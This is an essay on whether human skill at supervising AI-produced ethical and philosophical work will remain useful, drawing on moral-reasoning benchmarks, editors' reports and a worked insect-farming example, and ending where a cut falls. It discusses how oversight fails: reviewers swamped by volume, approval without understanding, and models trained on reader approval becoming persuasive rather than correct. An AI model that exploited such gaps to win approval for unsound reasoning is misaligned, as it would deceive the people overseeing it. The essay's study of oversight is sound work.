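# Whether human supervisory skill will stay relevant as AI philosophical ability grows

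## What does it mean to supervise ethical inquiry done by AI?

Machine ethical inquiry is research on moral and other value questions in which AI systems produce the arguments, objections or conclusions. A health ministry might ask a language model for a memo on the ethics of embryo screening, or a charity might have AI agents compare how much different animals matter morally. Supervisory skill is the ability to set the question for such an inquiry, judge the reasoning and decide what to accept. People disagree about whether this skill will stay useful as models get better at philosophy, and the answer affects what universities, funders and AI companies should pay for now.

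Philosophers already face a version of the problem. In a passage that appears in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Eric Schwitzgebel argued that journals should reject AI-written submissions. He granted that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time, and he argued that an expert's effort to find the right words is some evidence that a text deserves their attention, while an expert's agreement with a model's finished draft is weaker evidence. He wrote that nodding along while reading is very different from producing a text oneself. A supervisor who reads an AI's finished ethical argument and decides whether to agree is giving the kind of assent he distrusts.

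Ethics is also hard to supervise because it lacks ground truth, an independently known correct answer against which one can score a judgement. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible correct answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress on it by debating arguments. Whether the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences is a conceptual question, unlike whether a certain chemical causes cancer. Forecasters also lack ground truth when they make a prediction, but they get it once the predicted date arrives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that ethics never gets ground truth this way. One can watch moral opinion converge on a view, but the convergence doesn't show that the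 view is right.

Without an answer key, moral philosophers mostly work towards reflective equilibrium, in which their principles and their judgements about cases fit together. Someone might begin with firm judgements about particular cases, look for a principle that explains them, find that it has an ugly implication elsewhere, and then give up either the principle or one of the judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and adds that principles and theories have influence only through the judgements of the person deliberating. So an AI can supply thousands of principles and objections, but on this method someone still has to find them convincing.

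Scalable oversight, a neighbouring problem in AI research, covers methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system, usually with AI help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on making good use of scarce human attention, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on systems that might outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Supervision can fail well before overtaking, the point at which AI reasoning on a class of questions is better than that of the best human experts. Bodkin and colleagues, who write about AI-written code, argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before its content exceeds what experts can understand. In a comment under the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Patrick Lin raised a similar worry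 about online discussion, that a disputant with AI can produce arguments faster than any human can answer them.

### A report on insect farming

Suppose a government asks an AI system about the ethics of insect farming and receives a long report arguing for a ban. The subject is a real one. Farms rear trillions of insects a year, more than all other livestock combined, according to Food Manufacturing's *Insects Are Everywhere in Farming and Research*. The European Union's directive on the welfare of farm animals does not cover them, as *Identification of Legal Barriers to the Rearing and Processing of Insects* explains. Stripped down, the AI's argument might run like this:

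1. Farms kill trillions of insects every year.
2. There is a real chance that insects can suffer.
3. If an activity may cause severe suffering, and giving it up costs little, a society should give it up.
4. Giving up insect farming costs little.
5. So the government should ban insect farming.

Whoever supervises this report has to set the question, check the inferences, judge the premises, weigh the whole case, and decide whether to act on it.

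A human supervisor can set the question before the model writes anything, and that choice can determine much of the answer. In a question about banning insect farming, for example, the supervisor has to decide whether the term covers keeping bees for pollination, silkworms for thread and cochineal insects for dye. Asking for arguments for and against a ban also leaves out the option of letting farms operate under welfare rules, which the Netherlands has adopted. AI may come to share the task of setting questions. Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, whose entry appears in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, want governments to have AI advisers that answer the questions people should have asked.

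Checking the inferences means asking whether each step follows from the ones before it. Here the last step does not, because the premises support the claim that a society should give up insect farming, while the conclusion is that a government should forbid it. The report needs a further premise about when the state may prohibit what people ought not to do. Formal verification, in which a computer checks by fixed rules whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, would expose this gap once someone had translated the argument into logical notation, but it could not show that the premises were true.

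That is a separate job, and in this case an awkward mixture of science and ethics. The principle about severe suffering is a version of the precautionary principle, which *Feeder Insects*, a paper on live feeding in zoos, applies to animals that may or may not be sentient (capable of feeling). According to the paper, it is unclear how likely insects are to be sentient and what would cause them severe pain if they were. Pain may also not be the right premise. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects*, a review of how producers kill the animals, describes approaches in welfare science that assess whether an animal functions well and can cope with its surroundings. It also cites the Jain principle of non-violence towards all living beings. A supervisor who doubted that flies feel anything could still agree with the report on one of these other grounds.

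Weighing the whole case is harder to break into steps. If one trillion insects are killed and there is a one in a hundred chance that insects are sentient, the expected number of sentient animals killed is ten billion. The inquiry then has to settle whether a small probability multiplied by an enormous number should outweigh the certain losses of farmers and their customers. Anyone who thinks it should must also consider what that principle implies elsewhere, such as for crop pesticides or the fruit flies in genetics laboratories, and may then revise it. A report can pass a line-by-line check and still get this weighing wrong. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, describes the general form of this failure as a plan that is smart without being wise, in which each clever step follows well from the last but together they lead away from the plan's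 purpose.

Deciding whether to act is different again, because it depends on more than what one believes. *Identification of Legal Barriers* reports a consensus that a precautionary approach to insect welfare is right, even though it remains unclear whether farmed insects are aware of anything. A minister could also find the report persuasive and still not act, because a ban would be hard to reverse or would move production abroad.

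AI may not overtake humans at all these tasks at once. A model could be better than every human expert at spotting invalid steps in an argument and still judge poorly which question to ask.

### Two views about present effort

Most people see some use in both trained humans and automated checks. Carlsmith's list of tools for getting good philosophy out of AI systems includes expert human evaluation and, as the next step, scalable oversight that goes beyond what experts can evaluate. People disagree about where additional money and talent should go.

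The case for training people to direct and judge AI work begins with the lack of known correct moral answers to score an automated checker against. Without them, confidence in the checker has to come from people who can tell good moral reasoning from bad, and those people have to learn how. Oscar Delaney, another prize-winner in the AI Impacts competition, argues that early advanced AI systems must give justifications that a human can check. Such justifications are of little use if no human is able to check them. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless.

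They also cite evidence that people may not keep the necessary skill without deliberate effort. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, software developers learned a new programming library with or without AI help. AI use impaired their conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it did not significantly improve their efficiency. The same may not hold for moral philosophy, but the worry still applies, because people who let a model do their reasoning get less practice at it. Some training has begun. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* describes a nine-week summer programme that teaches graduate students in ethics and philosophy of science about AI and computation, with AI firms' demand for such skills in mind.

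The argument for building automated verification and AI critique is that models are improving quickly. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to become better than the best human philosophers at formulating objections and distilling claims. If so, someone who spends years learning to catch a model's mistakes may finish training just as the remaining mistakes become too hard for them to catch. Automated methods, however, can improve along with the models they check. In AI critique, one AI system looks for flaws in another's output or its own. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that human philosophers grade the first AIs on the quality of their reasoning, those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. An AI evaluator is also easy to copy and can read every page of every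 report.

Two more of the competition's prize-winners belong on this side. Jimmy Alfonso Licon argues that philosophers who care about finding deep truths have reason to help create artificial philosophers who will eventually be better at finding them. Gabriel Recchia more modestly proposes building datasets that draw out skills such as detecting errors and misleading statements, which requires no access to unpublished models.

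Both positions have a weakness that their defenders can see. The ladder needs skilled humans on its bottom rung, so even those who want to automate supervision have to train some people, and the disagreement is then over how many and for how long. They also need evidence that machine checking works where no program can confirm the answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that an AI critic helped a weaker AI judge in some pairings of models, but they tested this on code and logic puzzles and leave its value in less checkable fields as a hypothesis. Those who would train people, meanwhile, need to explain what the training is good for once the models surpass the people trained.

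The choice is pressing because AI models change faster than people can train as philosophers. A doctorate in philosophy commonly takes five years or more, and judgement keeps maturing afterwards, while new models appear within months. A student who starts this year will graduate to find systems that nobody has built yet. Habits of supervision can also disappear in less time than a degree takes. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who recalls that people were still reading the code perhaps one and a half model generations ago, and who now sees no choice but to have another copy of the model read it. A nine-week course only partly avoids the problem, because it adds knowledge of AI to philosophical training that its students already have. If a country lets the longer training lapse and then finds that automated checks do not work for ethics, it cannot quickly regain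 its experts.

### Accuracy, added value and authority

"Will human judgement still matter?" can mean at least three things: whether a human judges more accurately than the AI, whether human judgement adds anything to the AI's, or whether a human should have the final say. People who argue about supervision often switch between these questions, which can have different answers.

Comparing the accuracy of a human and an AI treats them as two judges working separately. A model that draws on the whole entomological literature may well beat any single expert at judging whether flies react to injury as animals in pain do. The comparison is harder to make for the moral premises, because there is no ground truth to score either side against. It becomes harder even to define if the aim is what Carlsmith calls human-like philosophy, the kind humans would endorse on reflection.

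A human supervisor who is less accurate than the AI can still help catch its mistakes. Suppose the AI answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and the human 70 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. (These figures are invented, and in ethics nobody could measure them.) Out of every hundred questions, the two will agree on 66, and those answers will be right about 95 per cent of the time. On the other 34, the AI will be right only about 79 per cent of the time. The human should therefore never overrule the AI just because they disagree, but the disagreement shows which answers are worth checking again. All of this depends on the mistakes being independent. Schwitzgebel worries that a text's phrasing and hidden presuppositions slip into the reader's own thinking. A supervisor influenced in this way by the AI's writing will tend to repeat its errors, so agreement between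 them will be very weak evidence that an answer is right.

Authority is separate from both. A parliament could reasonably keep the final vote on banning insect farming even if the AI reasoned better than every member, because the members answer to the people who would live under the ban. Judges already rule on cases in which expert witnesses know far more than they do. A moral philosopher who argues better than the AI about insects does not gain the right to close a farm by doing so.

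A right to decide does depend on skill in one respect, though. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued a consensus statement against letting AI systems replicate or upgrade themselves without explicit human approval and participation. Bodkin and colleagues argue that an organisation meaningfully complies with this only if its people understand what they are approving. By that standard, a minister who signed the ban on insect farming but could not explain the case for it would have the final say in name only.

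## How good is AI at ethics and philosophy, and will it overtake experts?

Training people to supervise ethical inquiry makes the most sense if AI models still make mistakes that trained people can catch. Without an answer key, researchers cannot simply count those mistakes. Some have instead asked readers which answers they prefer. Others have asked philosophers to list what a good answer should contain, then checked how much of the list a model covers.

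### Blind comparisons with human writers

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why some act was or was not wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair. A student in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other, which the researchers chose as the best from a class of 68. Before learning that a computer had written any of the passages, participants rated GPT-4's as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, and agreed with them more, but saw no difference in compassion. Once they learned that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, the median participant correctly identified the chatbot's passage seven times in ten.

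That was an easy test. The acts included robbing a passer-by at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and almost anyone can explain what is wrong with robbery. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a much stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

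People may have been rating the prose. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, which The Decoder reports as a partial explanation of its scores. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues in the same journal, makes the same objection to their study. GPT-4's passages in that study were also about a quarter longer than the students'.

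Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove this difference. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, and used twenty dilemmas that the New York Times had published after the model's release. Lay participants still chose GPT-4's advice as more useful 59.6 per cent of the time, so style is probably not the whole explanation, though one sample reply matches style only roughly. MBA students chose GPT-4's advice 51.3 per cent of the time, and a panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5 per cent of the time. But only eleven panel members made the direct choice, so the true figure for the panel could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. That range is too wide to tell whether experts find GPT-4's advice as useful as Appiah's.

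Even a large and clear preference for some advice would not show that the advice was right. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that someone reading quickly may reject an answer because Appiah had thought about it for longer than they had. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers who matched the styles, told the magazine that someone skilled at persuasion can also persuade him that their ethical advice is good. Direct evidence shows that appealing advice can be faulty. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researcher Maximilian Maier warned against relying on such advice uncritically. His team found that models favoured inaction over action even more than people do, and leaned towards "yes" or "no" in a way that people did not. A model that leans towards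 one of these answers may change its advice when someone rewords the question.

All these comparisons used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about current ability. They are better evidence that many people will accept a model's moral reasoning on its merits when they don't know its source. In *A moral Turing test*, participants who preferred AI-written justifications in complex personal cases tended not to believe that an AI had written them.

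### Tests that experts helped to build

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, almost two thirds of them with doctorates. For each of 1,000 scenarios, an expert wrote at least twenty criteria that good reasoning should meet, 23,018 in all, and a second expert reviewed the list. In one scenario, someone wonders whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked with care. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. The experts weighted each criterion by importance, with negative weights for faults such as harmful advice, and a language model then checked each AI response against the list.

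This design has an advantage over asking people which answer they like, because two responses can reach opposite conclusions and both score well. To test this, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for each side of thirty dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. A perfect response would score 1, so philosophers who were trying to reason well in about 500 words still fell far short of full marks. A model with a middling score is therefore not necessarily worse than an expert.

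The fourteen models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chiu and colleagues concentrated on thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer. On average, the traces satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9 per cent of those about justifying trade-offs between conflicting considerations. The second figure comes from the paper's results table, while its text gives 41.5 per cent. In a case about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to connect students' dependence on the tutor with their chances at the next tournament.

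More important for forecasting, the scores had almost no correlation with performance in mathematics, coding or general reasoning. If this result holds, progress in those subjects is a poor guide to progress in ethics. But some of the missing correlation may come from differences in what AI companies let researchers see. Companies usually release only summaries of their models' thinking, so for many of the models the test scored a summary, and a terse summary loses marks for everything it leaves out. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last or nearly last on most parts of the thinking-trace test. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) compared thirteen models on their open-ended answers to the same scenarios, and there Gemini 2.5 Pro came first.

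Zhu and Lazar's more basic complaint was that the philosophers had to list what matters in a case, whereas the models had to write an analysis, and a good analysis doesn't mention everything. So they gave the models the philosophers' task on a sample of 100 cases. Claude Opus 4.6's lists captured 89.0 per cent of the content of the human lists, by weight, compared with 88.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 83.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

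The models also listed points that the philosophers had left out, more than twice as many as the other way round. Well over half of the models' extra points, though, concerned how to reason, such as framing the dilemma fairly, separating fact from assumption or admitting uncertainty. On points about consequences, duties, rights and roles, the models led by only 1,448 to 1,330. Models more often raised deception and dignity where the philosophers had not, while the philosophers more often added effects on institutions, careers and relationships. A supervisor who knows a field well might still notice something about it that a model's list omits.

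Zhu and Lazar then turned to the original criteria and found many of them too narrow. MoReBench's instructions had asked for points that most good responses would include, yet some criteria bundled several demands together or required a point in a particular form. GPT-5.4 flagged and rewrote the offending criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, and together they altered 44 per cent of the total. The average score across thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. These are some of the individual scores:

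| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

Letting two of the models being tested rewrite the test is somewhat circular. Zhu and Lazar can answer that the standard came from the benchmark's own instructions, and that every model gained by a similar amount. More oddly, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 4B, which are small enough to run on a good laptop, score about as well as the large models. Nobody who has used both would expect them to be equally good at philosophy. Either moral reasoning needs very little general ability or, more plausibly, a checklist stops separating stronger models from weaker ones once they know the considerations that usually come up.

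For the same reason, the table is a poor guide to how the newest models would do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released stronger systems, but these may not score higher on this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on both versions, and the rewritten version leaves little room for higher scores.

Zhu and Lazar accept that their method does not fully test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations behind it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for mismatches between the two. The study gave thirteen models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Other language models then sorted more than 600 responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment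 (stage 1) to universal ethical principles (stage 6). They placed 86 per cent in stages 5 and 6, where about 20 per cent of human responses typically fall.

Kasat and colleagues suspect that the models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without doing the reasoning, which they call moral ventriloquism. The stage scores alone are weak evidence for this, because a moral philosopher who did the reasoning would probably also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas. The comparison with ordinary adults shows only that the models reason differently from them, and good philosophy doesn't require reasoning like an ordinary adult.

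Their evidence about choices is more troubling, because some models gave high-minded justifications for actions that fitted a lower stage better. This gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1. The fault may therefore shrink as models improve, though AI judges made these classifications and no philosopher checked the arguments. Models' moral judgements can also be unstable, which one good answer would not reveal. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted them by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

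Together, the expert-built tests suggest that current models notice the main moral considerations in a case. Asked about insect farming, a good model would probably mention the farmers, the insects, the uncertainty about sentience and the risk of moving production abroad. The tests provide much less evidence about whether it would weigh these correctly, and almost none about whether it could come up with an idea that the experts who wrote the criteria hadn't thought of.

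### What philosophers make of AI-written work

Original philosophy is harder to score, so the best evidence is the opinion of people who read a lot of it. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, rates current models above most undergraduates but below doctoral students and professional philosophers. That is one reader's impression, but journal editors have had similar ones.

As an editor, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran has handled about a dozen submissions that he suspected an AI had largely written. Only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee, he wrote in the comments on *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, a 2026 Daily Nous post. The others set up formal machinery and never used it, or announced an argument and never gave it. About half of them defended the same thesis, that AI has built-in limits and so cannot know things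 or testify to them. Easwaran is open to publishing AI-written philosophy, and he often found an interesting idea in these papers that he wished someone would develop properly.

Daniel Greco, another philosopher who edits and referees, said in the same discussion that he had not yet seen a paper that he thought was good but suspected an AI had written. The papers he does suspect go on for pages with very little substance. Graham Harman estimated that at least half the sentences in an article he had recently reviewed were little more than lists of terms.

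These reports are subject to selection bias. Editors notice AI writing when it is bad in a recognisable way, but they might mistake an excellent paper written mostly by AI for a human's. The people who submit the bad papers may also be the least careful AI users, or may not be using the best models. Still, if models could easily write publishable philosophy, sympathetic editors like Easwaran and Greco would probably have seen more of it by now.

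The AI Philosophy Competition should give a fairer picture. According to a notice on bubbles.town, its organisers, Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore, want to measure AI's philosophical ability in a way that other philosophers can inspect. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to generate most of the text, but entrants could give it some guidance and had to report how they produced each essay. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne, Easwaran and Greco. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027. First prize is $3,000, and a separate pool of $5,000 rewards inventive methods.

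A strong winning essay would show that a model, with some help and many attempts, can produce philosophy that leading philosophers respect. It would not show that models do so reliably, because entrants could generate hundreds of drafts and submit the best. It also would not show that AI had overtaken human experts, because no human-written essays compete for the prizes. A weak set of entries would be harder to interpret, because the prizes are small and the people best at getting models to write good philosophy may not have entered.

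The methodology reports could be more useful than the ranking. If the best essay came from a short prompt, the human contribution was small. If it took weeks of a philosopher choosing the thesis, rejecting bad arguments and asking for better ones, the essay would be good evidence that supervisory skill matters. If the winning techniques only patch faults that AI companies are about to fix, though, their advantage won't last.

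### Will philosophy keep pace with mathematics and code?

AI already produces important results in mathematics. Greco thinks philosophy may follow, but he isn't sure that success in mathematics will carry over, because the standards for good philosophy may be too "squishy" to train for in the same way.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, has developed this doubt furthest. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he observes that people seem able to make progress on philosophical questions without understanding how. He also suggests that philosophy is what people fall back on when a problem is unlike those their usual methods were made for. Machine learning tends to be weakest on such problems, because a model learns from examples and may fail on cases that don't resemble them.

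This makes training difficult. A company that wants a model to write better code can run the code and reward the model when it works. To train a better philosopher, it has to reward good arguments, and nobody can write down a rule for recognising them. It could instead reward the arguments that human readers approve of, but the ratings of GPT-4o and Appiah suggest that readers may approve of warm and confident prose. A model trained on their approval could improve at persuading people much faster than at being right.

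Timothy Williamson's work suggests a more hopeful view. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he denies that philosophers have a special method. Suppose a man glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, and so forms a true belief about the time. Most people judge that he doesn't know the time. Williamson thinks they reach that judgement using the ordinary ability to work out what would be true if things were different, which a walker also uses to work out where a falling rock would have landed if a bush had not stopped it. Philosophers then compare theories much as scientists do, by how well they fit the evidence and how simply and powerfully they explain it. If he is right, an AI that becomes excellent at scientific reasoning already has most of what it needs for philosophy, and nobody has to explain how philosophical method works first.

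This argument only partly answers Dai's worry. Philosophers and scientists may reason in the same way but get very different feedback. Failed predictions will eventually expose a physicist's bad judgement, but a moral philosopher can have a long and successful career despite having bad judgement. Williamson himself argues in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024) that philosophers often adjust their theories to fit mistaken judgements about cases. A model that learned philosophy from its literature could learn to do the same.

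So the disagreement is about whether skill that a model acquires where answers can be checked carries over to questions where they can't. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman that assumes it does. Developers would build several very capable AIs that reason differently. One might put great weight on intuitions about particular cases, and another on simplicity. The developers would see which did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about ethics. The plan should work if Williamson is right about philosophical method, but it could fail if ethics depends on having the right moral intuitions to begin with.

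The evidence on this transfer is mixed. Chiu and colleagues found no transfer from mathematics or coding to their moral scenarios, though the problem with thinking traces weakens that result. Cooper and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helps models a great deal in mathematics but hardly helped them judge the conceptual arguments in the dataset described in the previous section. But companies have put far more effort into coding than into philosophy, and their models have still surpassed most undergraduates at philosophy, so that progress must have come largely from general training.

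Some philosophers would reject the comparison with mathematics. Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, points out that disputes over free will or the basis of morality have lasted for millennia, and denies that they will ever produce a "pile of truths". He sees philosophy as closer to literature, the expression of a particular person's outlook and history. On that view, asking whether AI will overtake philosophers makes as little sense as asking whether it will overtake poets at being themselves. One commenter replied that philosophy's lack of settled answers looks like a selection effect, because philosophers stop counting a question as theirs once science settles it, as they did with whether matter is made of atoms. The commenter also suggested that the rejection of slavery might count as lasting progress in ethics.

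Another commenter, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, offered a middle position that seems about right for much academic work. Philosophers may not agree on which theory of the mind is true, but they know which objections each theory faces and which versions of it fail. Much research consists of taking a claim, trying objections against it, adjusting the claim and trying again. There are soon too many combinations for a person to work through, and AI seems likely to become superhuman at this kind of work. A government that wanted every serious objection to a ban on insect farming would benefit from such an AI even if moral philosophers never settled anything.

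### Competence by default, or only coherence

On the most optimistic view, nobody needs to train AI for philosophy. Evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, not for true beliefs about ethics or the nature of time. General intelligence helped them survive and reproduce, and people later used it to do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that superintelligent AI might acquire philosophical competence in the same way, as a by-product of becoming good at everything else. He also notes that philosophy needs few experiments, so AIs could progress quickly once they were good at it.

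He raises a serious objection to his own argument, which is that better reasoning may only make a set of beliefs more coherent. An AI might start from the principle that only beings able to make agreements have moral claims on anyone, which excludes babies. A human who noticed this would normally give up the principle. But the AI could just as consistently accept that babies have no moral claims, and become more coherent by doing so. More intelligence would help it find the remaining contradictions, but not decide which belief to drop.

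Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and their answers reflect common moral views, such as that intense, pointless pain is bad. This makes the example of the babies less worrying in practice, though a model that learns human moral intuitions will also learn human prejudices. Another worry is that a being without feelings cannot really grasp why pain is bad, even if it can say so fluently. Bentham's Bulldog replies that such an AI could still use reflective people's judgements as a guide, and that if ethics really requires consciousness, people should build conscious AIs to do it, though creating a being that can suffer in order to get better moral advice would itself raise difficult moral questions.

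The objection also counts less against AI overtaking experts than it first appears to, because the best human experts have no guarantee that their own starting points are right either. Much of their work is the search for reflective equilibrium, which means revising principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. An AI with ordinary human intuitions and a superhuman ability to find contradictions would be better than any philosopher at a large part of the job, even if it never discovered a moral truth. Bentham's Bulldog also distinguishes finding the right answers from doing better than humans. He puts the chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 per cent, but thinks AIs will probably get closer to those answers than humans do.

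That seems a reasonable bet, though the evidence doesn't show when it will happen. AI is probably closest to overtaking experts at listing considerations and generating objections, which it already does well and which depend most on speed and memory. The empty papers that Easwaran and Greco receive suggest that it is further behind at choosing an idea worth a paper and carrying the argument through. A supervisor hired today may therefore find that the model can produce more objections than they can, but that they still have to tell it which ones matter.

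## Can people judge philosophical work that is better than their own?

To tell a model which of its objections matter, a supervisor has to judge objections they might never have thought of. People do this in other parts of life. For example, someone who could never write a detective story can still tell that one solution fits the clues better than another. The evaluation gap is the difference between how well someone can recognise good work and how well they can produce it. If this gap is wide in ethics, trained people could supervise AI for some time after it surpasses them, but if it is narrow, their training will lose much of its value at about that moment. Adelstein said in an interview for the research group Forethought that if an AI did become superhuman at philosophy, people might not be able to tell.

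### Recognising and inventing

The case for relying on the gap runs roughly like this:

1. Recognising a good argument is easier than inventing it.
2. So an expert can correctly judge some arguments that are better than any they could produce.
3. For a while after overtaking, most AI arguments will be only moderately better than the experts' own.
4. So for that while, experts can still supervise AI.

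History gives some support to the claim that recognising good philosophical work is easier than producing it. Many philosophers used to take knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two cases in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck, and most philosophers who read it agreed that the people in the cases lacked knowledge. They accepted within minutes an objection they had not found themselves. But Bertrand Russell had described a similar case in 1948, in which a man reads the correct time from a stopped clock, and hardly anyone noticed that it was a counterexample to the same definition until Gettier explained what such cases showed.

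Researchers who collect expert judgements also rely on judging being easier than writing. According to *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post about teaching a model to rate philosophical critiques, people find it much more demanding to write exemplary reasoning about a critique than to say whether the critique is good, so the project used ratings.

Judging an argument takes some invention too, though, because a judge has to be fairly confident that no strong objection exists, and looking for objections is inventive work. Suppose the report on insect farming never mentions that fish farms use insects as feed in place of wild-caught fish, so a ban might kill more fish. A supervisor who is told this will see at once that it matters, but one who has to think of it unaided may approve the report. The evaluation gap is therefore widest when someone has already put the objection next to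 the argument, and it may be very narrow for a person reading alone.

Even if people can judge philosophical work that is far better than their own, AI work will eventually become too advanced for experts to follow. How long that will take is uncertain, but with new models every few months, it may not be long. A chain of AI evaluators would need the same ability to judge work better than their own, since each generation must evaluate a more capable one.

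Experts disagree even about very short arguments, which should be the easiest to judge. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models look for counterexamples to definitions of twenty ordinary concepts and then repair the definitions. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated sixty counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5. All five accepted that a stressed professional poker player refutes the definition of a game as an activity done for fun, but they disagreed about whether a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again" refutes the definition of accusing as saying that someone did something wrong. Pairs of raters agreed on 57 to 78 per cent of the items, which is only fair to moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

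The raters were also much stricter than Opus 4.5, accepting 32 per cent of its counterexamples on average, while the model accepted 60 per cent. When a rater and the model disagreed, the rater was nearly always the one rejecting the counterexample. That could mean trained people catch bad counterexamples that the model misses, or that they are too harsh. Still, the raters' majority verdict agreed with the model more closely than four of the five raters did individually, which suggests a panel's verdict is less noisy than one person's.

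The gap should shrink as arguments get longer. If a supervisor judges each step correctly 98 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of misjudging at least one step is about 10 per cent in a five-step argument and 45 per cent in a thirty-step one. (The figures are invented, but any small error rate has this effect.) A long argument can also contain a flaw that nobody can locate. Cooper and colleagues think that such obfuscated arguments are at least as much of a problem in philosophy as elsewhere.

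A different problem arises when the work uses unfamiliar concepts. A moral philosopher in 1600 could not have properly assessed the argument that a one in a hundred chance of sentience matters a great deal when there are a trillion insects, because nobody had yet worked out the mathematics of probability. They could have learned it, but only with time and a good teacher. Mathematicians may already be in this position. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found OpenAI's new manuscripts so badly written that nobody could read them without AI help, though she expected to learn a lot from them. Mathematicians can at least have a computer check a proof that no human understands, but philosophers can't check a new moral concept that way.

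Some arguments are short and clear but depend on an intuition that people dispute. *Where Intuitions Conflict* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a paper in which the philosopher Joshua Knobe says experimental evidence points to conflict within individuals too. On his account, people often have two opposing intuitions, so that one person considering a puzzle about free will feels drawn in both directions. If so, a supervisor's agreement with an argument may depend on which of their intuitions the argument happened to bring out.

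### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

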